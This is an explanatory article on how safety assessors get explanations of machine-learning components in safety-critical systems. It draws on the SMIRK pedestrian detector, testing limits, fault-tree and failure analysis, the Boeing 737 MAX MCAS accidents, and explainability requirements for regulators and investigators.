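# Explaining machine-learning components in autonomous and safety-critical systems

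## Learned components in safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Aircraft flight controls, car brakes and hospital ventilators are examples. For decades, engineers built the software in these systems by writing down what it had to do and then writing code that did it. Many of these systems now also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Cars use them to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in X-rays. These components often work very well, but nobody wrote the rules that connect their inputs to their outputs, so developers have no design document that explains why a component behaves as it does.

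The safety assessor, who is independent of the developers and judges whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough, has the most reason to ask for an explanation. An assessor may work for a regulator, a certification body or the company developing the system. Assessors wanted explanations of complicated machines long before machine learning, and many of their questions were for people, such as why they chose a sensor, set a limit or accepted a risk. Explaining a neural network meets only part of this need.

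### A pedestrian detector and its hazards

SMIRK, a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking, is an example of a safety-critical system with learned components. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built it and published its full safety documentation. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle, but its design follows an earlier reference system for the same task. A radar finds objects ahead, and a short program calculates the time to collision. If that time falls below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network checks whether the image is too unlike the training data to trust, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

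A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. It may miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it may brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. The driver cannot counteract braking that has already begun. A vehicle without a driver would have no such safeguard against a missed pedestrian either.

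Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards, stating what the system must do to keep the risk acceptable. SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it must neither miss pedestrians nor brake for false detections. This is too general to test a neural network against, so engineers refine it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), whose method SMIRK follows, starts with a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away and refines it into requirements on the boxes that the network draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that holds the whole pedestrian. Borg and colleagues add detection rates for their network, which must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93%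 accuracy and may miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres. The camera delivers ten images a second, and in 99% of five-image sequences the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

These requirements hold only inside the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed and approved for. SMIRK's domain is deliberately very small. It covers a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

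A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The method that Borg and colleagues followed requires 34 items, including requirements, data sets, test results and pieces of argument, even for one component on an empty country road. The assessor's job is to find any step in the argument that does not hold.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

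In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe conventional development as a process in which engineers define requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and test the parts as they assemble them. In critical systems, they carry the key safety requirements through every stage. SMIRK's time-to-collision program is conventional software, so an assessor who wonders why the car reacted to an object can read the formula, find the four-second threshold and ask where it came from. Borg and colleagues took the threshold from the reference system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. It also fits the network's required range, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80 metres over which the network must recognise people.

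The pedestrian network, a few steps further along the same chain, can't be read in the same way. Its developers supplied images with a box around each person, and a training algorithm adjusted the network's numerical weights until its boxes matched theirs. Anyone can print out the weights, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and the patterns they encode together may not match the features a person would use. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes a change from deduction, in which programmers write the rules that govern a system, to induction, in which training generates the rules from examples.

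The data therefore become part of the specification, even if nobody intended this. The simulator used for SMIRK came with a catalogue of human figures in which every child was a boy and every road worker a man, so the data contain no girls or female road workers, although no requirement excluded them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what they have stated as explicit requirements. Conventional systems have this gap too, but it widens when a component takes over a judgement that a human driver used to make, such as what counts as a pedestrian. Developers may want to leave the details implicit in the data, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that this works worst for rare events, which include accidents.

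The contrast has limits. People still choose the training data, the type of network and the performance targets, and they can document those choices. Ordinary code also surrounds the network. But the network itself contains no written link from a given image to its output.

### What testing can and cannot establish

Testing shows a great deal about whether a detector works, and every safety case needs it. But failures must be so rare that testing alone may not show that a detector is reliable enough to use without explanation.

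Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is easy to misread as the probability that the system is good enough.

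SMIRK's final test set contains 1,848 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, arranged in a systematic grid of speeds, angles and distances. If the scenarios were instead independent samples of real traffic, and the network had handled every one correctly, the bound would be one failure in 616 encounters. Counting images instead of scenarios would make n much larger, but it would be a mistake because successive images of the same pedestrian are not independent trials.

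The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers failures that would normally destroy a large aeroplane and kill many people. It puts their acceptable probability at around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours in representative conditions, or 34 years with ten thousand copies of the system running day and night.

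The difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability by testing is not unique to machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that it also applies to conventional flight software. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one per ten billion hours. At that rate, they calculated, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years even with 10,000 copies on test. Fixing faults as they are found does not make the approach feasible. For one experimental program, they extrapolated that it would take about 340,000 years of testing to find the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the target.

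When approving aircraft, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. It relies on analysis, on designs in which no single failure is catastrophic, and on development assurance, in which engineers show that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. Knowledge of the design makes up for what testing does not cover. Testing also leaves parts of a learned component's behavior unchecked, but engineers have much less knowledge of its design to make up for this.

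Safety is easier to demonstrate on roads, where the target is less strict than one in a billion per hour. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the study, showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers, takes 275 million miles without a death. A thousand cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need five and a half years. A large fleet in service can cover that distance, but a developer who wants approval before launch cannot, and the software will change in the meantime. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) objects that every code change resets the count to zero, because nobody can know whether the change introduced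 a new failure. It also notes that a company could easily accumulate miles on empty roads.

Resetting to zero is too strict if the assessor has other grounds for confidence, and Zhao and colleagues show how to take them into account. Their method starts from a limited prior belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the system meets its engineering goal", and assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits it. If the target is one failure in a billion hours and the engineering goal is a hundred times better, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs about 750 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in the target, a quarter of the original three billion. With 50% prior confidence the assessor needs nearly three billion hours, and with 95% none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts this method, still requires some road testing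 for each software version.

The conclusion here depends mostly on the prior belief, which someone has to justify. Zhao and colleagues would support it mainly with evidence from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods because they contain no machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Evidence about the network itself would also count, if it were good enough.

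A test can also mislead if its data are too similar to the training data. Borg and colleagues assigned each simulated figure to only one of three groups, for development, internal testing or final verification. This guards against a network that has merely memorised individual figures, but all the images still come from the same simulator. If the simulator drew a similar shadow at the feet of every figure, the network could come to depend on the shadow. It would then pass the final test but might fail on a real road under cloud. Nothing suggests that SMIRK's network does this, but its test scores could not rule it out.

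McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. On 231 patient admissions, the networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, too close to choose between. The team then estimated how much each input contributed to the output. The first network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and more to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more weight to age and gender. This does not prove the first network is safer or fairer, as McDermid and colleagues warn, but it gives a regulator a difference to ask about that the accuracy figures did not show.

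### Explanation and justification

For an assessor, an explanation is an account of how or why a system or component behaves as it does, suited to a given audience and purpose. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a detector reported no pedestrian in a particular image, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as whether the detector generally depends on shadows. According to McDermid and colleagues, global explanations suit regulators, who must approve a system before release, and both kinds suit accident investigators.

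Transparent models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a person to follow directly, so they need no separate explanation. Some researchers hold that critical decisions should use only transparent models. McDermid and colleagues disagree, arguing that these models are less powerful than many alternatives and may perform worse, which is itself a safety problem in a pedestrian detector.

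Engineers usually rely on post hoc explanations for neural networks. A separate method computes these after training, and they are usually approximations. One may, for example, colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. If the coloured patch covers a pedestrian's body but the network is responding to the shadow, the explanation is unfaithful, and it is worse than having none because it shows the assessor exactly what they hoped to see.

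Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not answer some of the assessor's questions, such as why it is acceptable for the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians. One could argue that a single missed image matters little because the next arrives a tenth of a second later, and that the limit on misses in five-image sequences guards against repeated misses. That argument is a justification, a reason why a design choice or a risk was acceptable. People give justifications, and other people can dispute them. McDermid and colleagues firmly distinguish justifications from explanations. Their methods can show which features influence a model, but the reasons for letting the model become that way must come from the people who trained it.

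The figures used to develop SMIRK were a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. A child appears only in the final verification set, because the images vary so little that Borg and colleagues did not want any figure in two sets. An explanation method might reveal how the network responds to a child, but whether it was right to train the network without children is a question for the developers.

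## How engineers explain complex systems that contain no machine learning

Engineers have long-established ways of explaining conventional systems to an assessor. They keep records that connect each hazard to the code and tests that deal with it, and before anyone uses the system, they analyse how it could fail. A learned component has to fit into this evidence, because the assessor is judging the whole car or aircraft.

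### From hazard to code and test

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It sets five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must maintain documented links, called traceability, from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The aircraft's safety analysis connects the requirements to hazards.

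Suppose SMIRK's time-to-collision program had to meet this standard. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. One resulting requirement is to check the camera image when the time to collision falls below four seconds. A comparison in the code implements this requirement, and a tester checks it by letting the time fall from 4.1 to 3.9 seconds. An assessor can follow these links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement. Such code is a concern because nobody has considered when it might run.

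Programmers sometimes need a rule that no higher requirement calls for, such as how long to keep using the last radar reading when the signal drops out. They must report such a "derived requirement" to the safety analysts, who check whether it creates a new hazard. Tests must cover the code as well as the requirements. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when an object is close and the car is moving, they need one test where both conditions are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false.

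Terrier, who directs research programmes at the French institute CEA List, writes in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) that developers can justify any value in a conventional program from the requirements that produced it. In practice, the justification can be weak, for example when engineers inherit a threshold from an earlier product. Traceability also cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong, because engineers can implement a bad requirement correctly, test it thoroughly and trace it completely.

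### Three ways to analyse failure

Engineers look for incorrect or missing requirements by studying what could go wrong. In aviation, they first consider what would happen if each function failed or acted when it should not, and rate the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. This rating determines how much further analysis the developers must do.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail, then work out how each failure would affect the whole system and how it would be detected. A radar, for example, might stop sending data or report an object that isn't there. The method is good at finding single failures that are dangerous by themselves, but it can miss combinations because engineers usually consider one failure at a time.

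Engineers use a fault tree to find which combinations of failures could cause an event and how likely it is. They put the event at the top and work down through its causes. An OR gate joins causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all of them have to occur. In SMIRK, the car misses a pedestrian if the radar or the network fails to detect the person, or if one of the later checks wrongly rejects the detection. Ghost braking requires the radar to report an object on a collision course, the network to mistake it for a pedestrian, and the later checks to fail to reject the detection. The same parts therefore protect better against ghost braking than against missed pedestrians, and this design makes sense only because a driver is there to brake when the system misses someone.

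STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps engineers find ways a system could become dangerous even if every part works as designed. They draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller, human or automatic, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for possible causes, such as wrong feedback or two controllers working against each other.

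### A fault tree with a shared cause

A car might have two brake-control channels, either of which can stop it. In the fault tree, the top event is that both channels fail when the car needs to brake, so their branches meet at an AND gate. If each channel fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

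Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector or the same programming error. The probability of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The other failures are still independent, so the probability that both channels have one is (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009. The total probability of losing both channels is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, about 50 times higher than the first answer.

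Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third identical channel would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. To reduce the total to two in a million, engineers would have to cut the shared fraction from 5% to 0.1%. Joint failures are usually too rare for engineers to measure that fraction, so they estimate it from the design, for example from whether the channels have separate power supplies, wiring and software. An assessor who accepts the one-in-a-million figure is accepting an argument that the channels are independent. The fault tree shows how much the figure depends on independence, but it isn't evidence that the channels are independent.

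### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that contained no machine learning and followed a simple rule. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training.

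Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight. The rules required an FMEA and a fault tree only for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and Boeing drew no specific fault tree for this one. According to KNKT, an FMEA could have revealed that a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, because the system used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

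The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would react within three seconds. MCAS would move the stabiliser by 0.81° in that time, and would take just over nine seconds to move it the full 2.5° it could command. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, but did not use the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser back, until MCAS had been moving it for ten seconds. Each time the pilots used those switches, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds later. If they had not fully undone the previous movement, the next one added to it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would correct each one.

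Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6° per activation, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. Its simulator tests of an unintended activation went only as far as 0.6°. The stabiliser could move 4.2° nose-down in total, so at the higher limit, two uncorrected activations were enough to move it all the way.

Failure rates alone might not have ruled out the single sensor. Boeing reported 25 false stall warnings, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on the 737. That is about one per ten million hours, close to the limit that KNKT gives for a hazardous failure. KNKT's estimate for the MAX is ten times higher, but it is based on a single failure in a small fleet. A fault tree, however, would have shown the problem without any numbers, because a sensor failure would have led to the unintended activation with no AND gate in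 between.

People and organisations also contributed to the accident. A mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor that was misaligned by about 21° and did not record the installation test values. On the next flight, MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser trim. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta worked from that report and followed a procedure that could not have found a misaligned sensor. The next crew took off without knowing any of this. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises KNKT's conclusion as nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst but not the only cause.

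Some of this was hard to foresee or recognise. Engineers cannot easily predict by analysis how an aircraft will behave near a stall, and KNKT says it is not unusual to adjust the control software during flight tests. Pilots learn about runaway stabilisers, but a faulty activation looked different because the movement stopped when they trimmed and then began again. The same bad sensor set off a continuous stall warning and several other alerts, which made the cause harder to find.

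Boeing had other information that it did not pass on to the people who needed it. In 2016 it proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that the function worked in the background and pilots were unlikely to encounter it in normal operation. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasons in formal minutes. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher limit and updated one system description, but not the stabiliser safety assessment. KNKT concludes that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

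There was also a gap in traceability. The certified design included a warning, AOA DISAGREE, that would appear on every aircraft when the two sensors gave different readings. A subcontractor's software enabled the warning only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service. Boeing later decided the missing warning was not a safety issue and the fix could wait for the next software update. KNKT believes the crew of the earlier flight would probably have reported the warning if it had appeared, and the procedure for it would have led the engineer to the sensor.

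Whether Boeing hid information deliberately is a separate question. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and poor oversight by the FAA. It lists a "culture of concealment" among the main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. KNKT does not assign blame. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the House staff take as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

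### Explainability as a requirement

Boeing's engineers could have explained MCAS, but the Lion Air pilots did not know it existed. Calling a system explainable is therefore not very useful without saying to whom. In 2019, Köhl and colleagues proposed a template for explainability requirements. As *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes it, the template specifies a target group, a context, the thing that needs explaining and the aspect of it that matters. For MCAS, one such requirement might be that pilots can tell why the nose keeps dropping, and how to stop it, just after take-off and with other warnings sounding. A mechanic with a logbook and a few hours would need a different one. Chazette and colleagues rightly objected that the template leaves open what exactly a system has to explain, but engineers could use their hazard analysis to decide this.

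Köhl also took part in a January 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, on systems in which software controls physical processes. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) report in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* that the participants concluded explainability is always relative to an audience and a subject. Their example is a navigation system that directs a car off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. The full message log would explain the detour to an engineer, while a driver would need a symbol on the map. Both contain the same information, so developers can decide separately what information people need and how to present it.

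Under this definition, the explanation may come from the system itself, another system or a human expert. That suits safety assessment, where people do much of the explaining in documents and meetings. The seminar's safety and security group wanted developers to treat explanations as products in their own right throughout a system's life, and to reuse them. A safety engineer and a cyberattack investigator could then work from the same explanation.

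Checking whether a system meets such a requirement is harder. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) notes that explainability requirements are difficult to state precisely and must remain verifiable even though they describe communication with users. For the MCAS requirement, testers could put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, reproduce a faulty sensor and all the resulting alarms, and measure how long the pilots take to find the cause. KNKT recommended that regulators review manufacturers' design assumptions about pilots and make sure someone validates them.

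### Systems that explain themselves

Some researchers want systems to produce such explanations during operation. After the Dagstuhl seminar, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues developed a framework for this called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), which they describe in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). The system monitors its own behaviour and surroundings, then analyses the data to decide whether someone needs an explanation, because a user has asked or something unusual has happened. It builds the explanation from a causal model and puts it into a form that suits the recipient.

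Their example is a driver-assistance system at roadworks. Cars register with a controller, which tells each driver to pass or stop. One driver has to stop although the road ahead looks clear, and wonders why. The system could explain that another car is already coming through the narrow section, or that an ambulance has registered on the other side.

Blumreiter and colleagues describe two ways to build such an answer. Engineers can draw a tree of possible reasons for each event by hand, with a condition to check and a sentence to display at each branch. This method is simple and needs little or no change to the system, but it covers only events that the engineers expected. They can also write the system's rules as executable scenarios with reasons attached, which lets the system predict what will happen next as well. If these scenarios also serve as the control software, the explanation comes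 from the same rules as the behaviour, whereas a separate tree can become wrong when somebody changes the software. MAB-EX also allows a system to learn explanations for events that its designers did not expect, though an explanation may come too late for the person who first needed it. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) adds that building explanations during operation makes most sense for complex systems, including learning ones, whose designers cannot predict every situation that will need explaining.

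There is little evidence so far that self-explanation works in practice. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies published up to April 2025 and found only 24 that fitted their definition of self-explanation. They rated these on a scale from 0 to 5. No working system had got past level 2, at which a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and provides an explanation unprompted. MAB-EX reaches level 4, at which explanations adapt to the user's needs, but only as a design. They also found no accepted way to evaluate self-explanations and no study of whether the explanations remain stable under small changes.

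*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines earlier definitions, including Köhl's, into nine requirements. The most demanding is that a system must derive its explanations from provably correct models of itself and its surroundings. Leue and colleagues think a provably correct model of the system is achievable, but admit that a model of the surroundings always simplifies. They tested the requirements on two invented traffic scenarios without users, so it remains unknown whether a system that met them would help anyone.

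### What carries over to learned components

Engineers can analyze a whole system in almost the same way when it contains learned components. They can work out what happens when a detector misses a pedestrian, or draw the control loop between driver, detector and brakes, without knowing how the detector works. They can still say who needs an explanation and for what, and they must still record their reasons. Part of traceability also carries over, because developers can link a hazard to a required detection rate, and that rate to the data and tests behind it.

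The links end at the network's weights. Terrier notes that engineers can check some learned components, such as those for collision avoidance between aircraft, against a mathematical specification. Code coverage is of little use for a network. A typical image network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single test can run nearly all of its code and show almost nothing about how it will handle the next image. Most networks also cannot meet the demand for provably correct models, although the written rules around them may.

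Failure analysis is also harder for a neural network. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a radar can draw on experience of how radars break, but a network usually fails while running exactly as its developers built it, because it responds wrongly to certain images. Its failure probability therefore depends on the images it receives, and an estimate of 0.001 from clear days may be far too low for fog.

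This is a particular problem when engineers assume that components fail independently. Suppose they add a second pedestrian detector and multiply the two failure probabilities, as in the simple fault tree. If both networks had learned from SMIRK's development images, neither would have seen a child in training, and both might miss the same child. Separate computers and power supplies would not prevent that. The engineers would need evidence that the two networks fail on different images, or a second channel that detects people differently.

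## What safety assessors ask about a learned component

Assessors have to turn a requirement that a network be "explainable" into questions that specific evidence could answer, because nobody can say when engineers have met the requirement as worded. Engineers know what to do when assessors ask, for example, for evidence that two networks fail on different images.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests questions to ask developers, many of which concern people and records rather than the model. They include which decisions the system may influence, what it is unsuitable for, how the developers selected and labelled the data, how they will notice a decline in performance after release, and what the authority may inspect.

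An assessor mainly needs to know what the learned component is for, why the developers chose its data, what it relies on, where it fails, and what has changed since the last version.

### Five questions and their evidence

A component's purpose determines which of its errors matter most. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the developers of an automated car may accept many false detections to miss fewer pedestrians. SMIRK's developers could accept fewer, because its driver cannot counteract ghost braking. An assessor could therefore accept a network in one car and reject the same network in the other. The evidence of purpose is a written statement of what the component does, which hazards it can contribute to, where it may operate and what it should not be used for. Developers should also state whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect. EASA suggests that an AI-based software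 tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if people rely on those outputs unchecked in safety-related work.

The question about data is harder to answer. McDermid and colleagues give the example of showing that the training data cover every type of road junction in the country where a car will drive. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and other organisations, explains why such evidence has limits. Nobody can prove that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution, and that distribution is unknown for the images a car's camera might receive.

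Representative data are easier to collect for some applications than for others. Delseny and colleagues describe a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from a carefully calibrated process. The images differ mainly because patients differ in factors such as age, genetics and body size, so developers can group patients by these factors and sample from each group. For street scenes, Delseny and colleagues consider this futile unless developers severely restrict the operating domain, as SMIRK's developers did with their empty country road. Without such a restriction, developers can compare new images with the training data to detect some of the cases that the data do not represent, but they cannot guarantee in advance that no such cases exist.

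The white paper reports a disagreement about whether to require representative data only for the final test. That would be less work, but the paper warns that developers would discover weak training data late and assessors would lose one level of checking. If SMIRK's network missed children, for example, its developers would find out only in the final test. An assessor should therefore ask for the sampling plan, including the conditions the developers meant to cover, the number of examples of each, and their reasons for any gaps.

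Even good data may contain patterns that a network should not use. Delseny and colleagues mention a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A pedestrian detector might similarly depend on shadows. An explanation method can suggest that it does, but developers get much stronger evidence by removing the shadows from the test images and counting how many detections disappear.

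Carmakers already have a reason to do this kind of analysis. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, point to ISO 21448, a standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without any malfunction. It contains a recommendation to analyse learned software and show that its decisions depend on relevant data rather than on artefacts. Developers can make the result a pass-or-fail criterion. (XAI, short for explainable AI, is the usual name for research on explanation methods.)

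An assessor needs to know where a component fails, which an average detection rate does not show. For a pedestrian detector, for example, developers should break down their results by distance, lighting, clothing and age, and show the images that the network got wrong. Those images might include a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus. EASA also suggests asking whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones.

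Testers of ordinary software can cover many cases with a few tests. If a program has a threshold at 4 seconds and reacts correctly at 4.1 and 3.9, they can assume it will react correctly at 5 and 3, because the code treats all values on the same side of the threshold alike. One of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed called this assumption the "uniformity hypothesis" and said it does not hold for learned components. Nobody knows in advance which images a network treats alike, so testers who see it detect a man in a grey coat may learn little about whether it will detect a woman in a red one. Explanations of individual misses could help if they show that many different-looking failures have the same cause.

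Developers retrain networks often, and a new version can behave differently even if its score is the same. On a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, two versions of a detector could each miss 70, with no missed pedestrian in common. The assessor therefore needs a record of changes to the data, training settings and code, results for both versions on the same images, and a list of the pedestrians that only the new version misses. It also helps to know whether the two versions rely on the same features, since McDermid and colleagues' two ventilator networks had almost equal scores but relied on different ones.

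Some changes do not involve the network. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA considers a component that moves to a more critical function and so needs a higher level of rigour. The developers then have to work out which further objectives apply, though they can reuse old evidence that meets them. The operating domain can also change, for example when a new fashion in clothing makes pedestrians look less like those in the training data.

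Explanation methods help mostly with the questions about what a component relies on and where it fails. People have to answer the other questions from their records.

### Different people, different explanations

People other than assessors also want answers, and McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups. End users, such as car drivers, use the system directly. Expert users, such as clinicians, act on its outputs and may have to answer for the consequences. Prediction recipients, such as patients, do not use the system but are affected by its outputs. Service providers put a system forward for approval and vouch for it, and regulators approve it and oversee its use. McDermid and colleagues treat assessors as part of the regulatory system because assessors supply the expert scrutiny behind its decisions. The remaining groups are accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers,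 who may set stricter standards than the regulator.

They also distinguish explanations by whether people need them before, during or after an output, and list six purposes that an explanation can serve:

| Purpose | Example | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Anyone wants to understand the model or an output, which all the other purposes require | Global before release, local during and after an output |
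| Compliance | A regulator checks a system against the law or good practice | Global before release, local for continuing checks and for people with a legal right to information |
| Confidence | A clinician decides whether to act on a prediction | Global before release, local at the time of the output |
| Consent and control | A driver needs to understand why an automated car is handing back control | Local, at the time of the output |
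| Challenge | A patient disputes a prediction | Local, after the output |
| Continual improvement | Developers or investigators look for faults to correct | Global and local |

A regulator approving a system needs different explanations from an investigator studying an accident. The regulator seeks confidence and compliance before release, so McDermid and colleagues propose global explanations of the data and the model. They suggest methods such as finding the training examples that most influenced the model and finding small changes to an input that make the model fail. They list no need for explanations of single outputs at this stage.

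The investigator arrives after the event and seeks clarity, compliance and improvement. McDermid and colleagues propose giving the investigator a local explanation of the output involved, such as which features contributed most to it or what change to the input would have led to a different result. They also propose global explanations of the model, and both local and global explanations of the data. If a car hit a child its detector had missed, for example, the investigator would ask why the detector missed this child in these images, whether the training data included similar children, and whether the detector misses children in general. A regulator could have asked that last question before the car went on sale.

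This division is a little too neat, because an assessor who reviews failed tests before release also has to explain single outputs. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward notes that explanations of a model's decisions can help developers find the causes of its weaknesses during verification. Ward adds that projects have different priorities. One may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and most needs to predict what the model will do. The timing can also be divided into more stages. A technical specification on explainability from ISO/IEC (2025) gives guidance for every stage from the first idea for a system to its retirement.

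McDermid and colleagues call their scheme a starting point. They based the six purposes on their own experience working with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm which groups have which purposes. Interviews offer a partial check on how the scheme matches groups to purposes.

### What practitioners expect from explanation methods

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explanation methods, certification or both between January and March 2024. They wanted to know whether explanation methods help developers find faults, and whether these methods could help certify a system.

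Explanation methods were mostly useful for finding faults. Interviewees had used them to discover errors in an image application and bias in a text application, to check whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and to understand their data better. Other projects had failed because the explanations were too complicated for their audience, because domain experts had no time to study them, or because nobody knew enough to judge whether a correlation made sense. Several interviewees reported trouble with time series, such as sensor readings. Many developers chose SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, because it was free and easy to use, although they knew of criticisms of its reliability.

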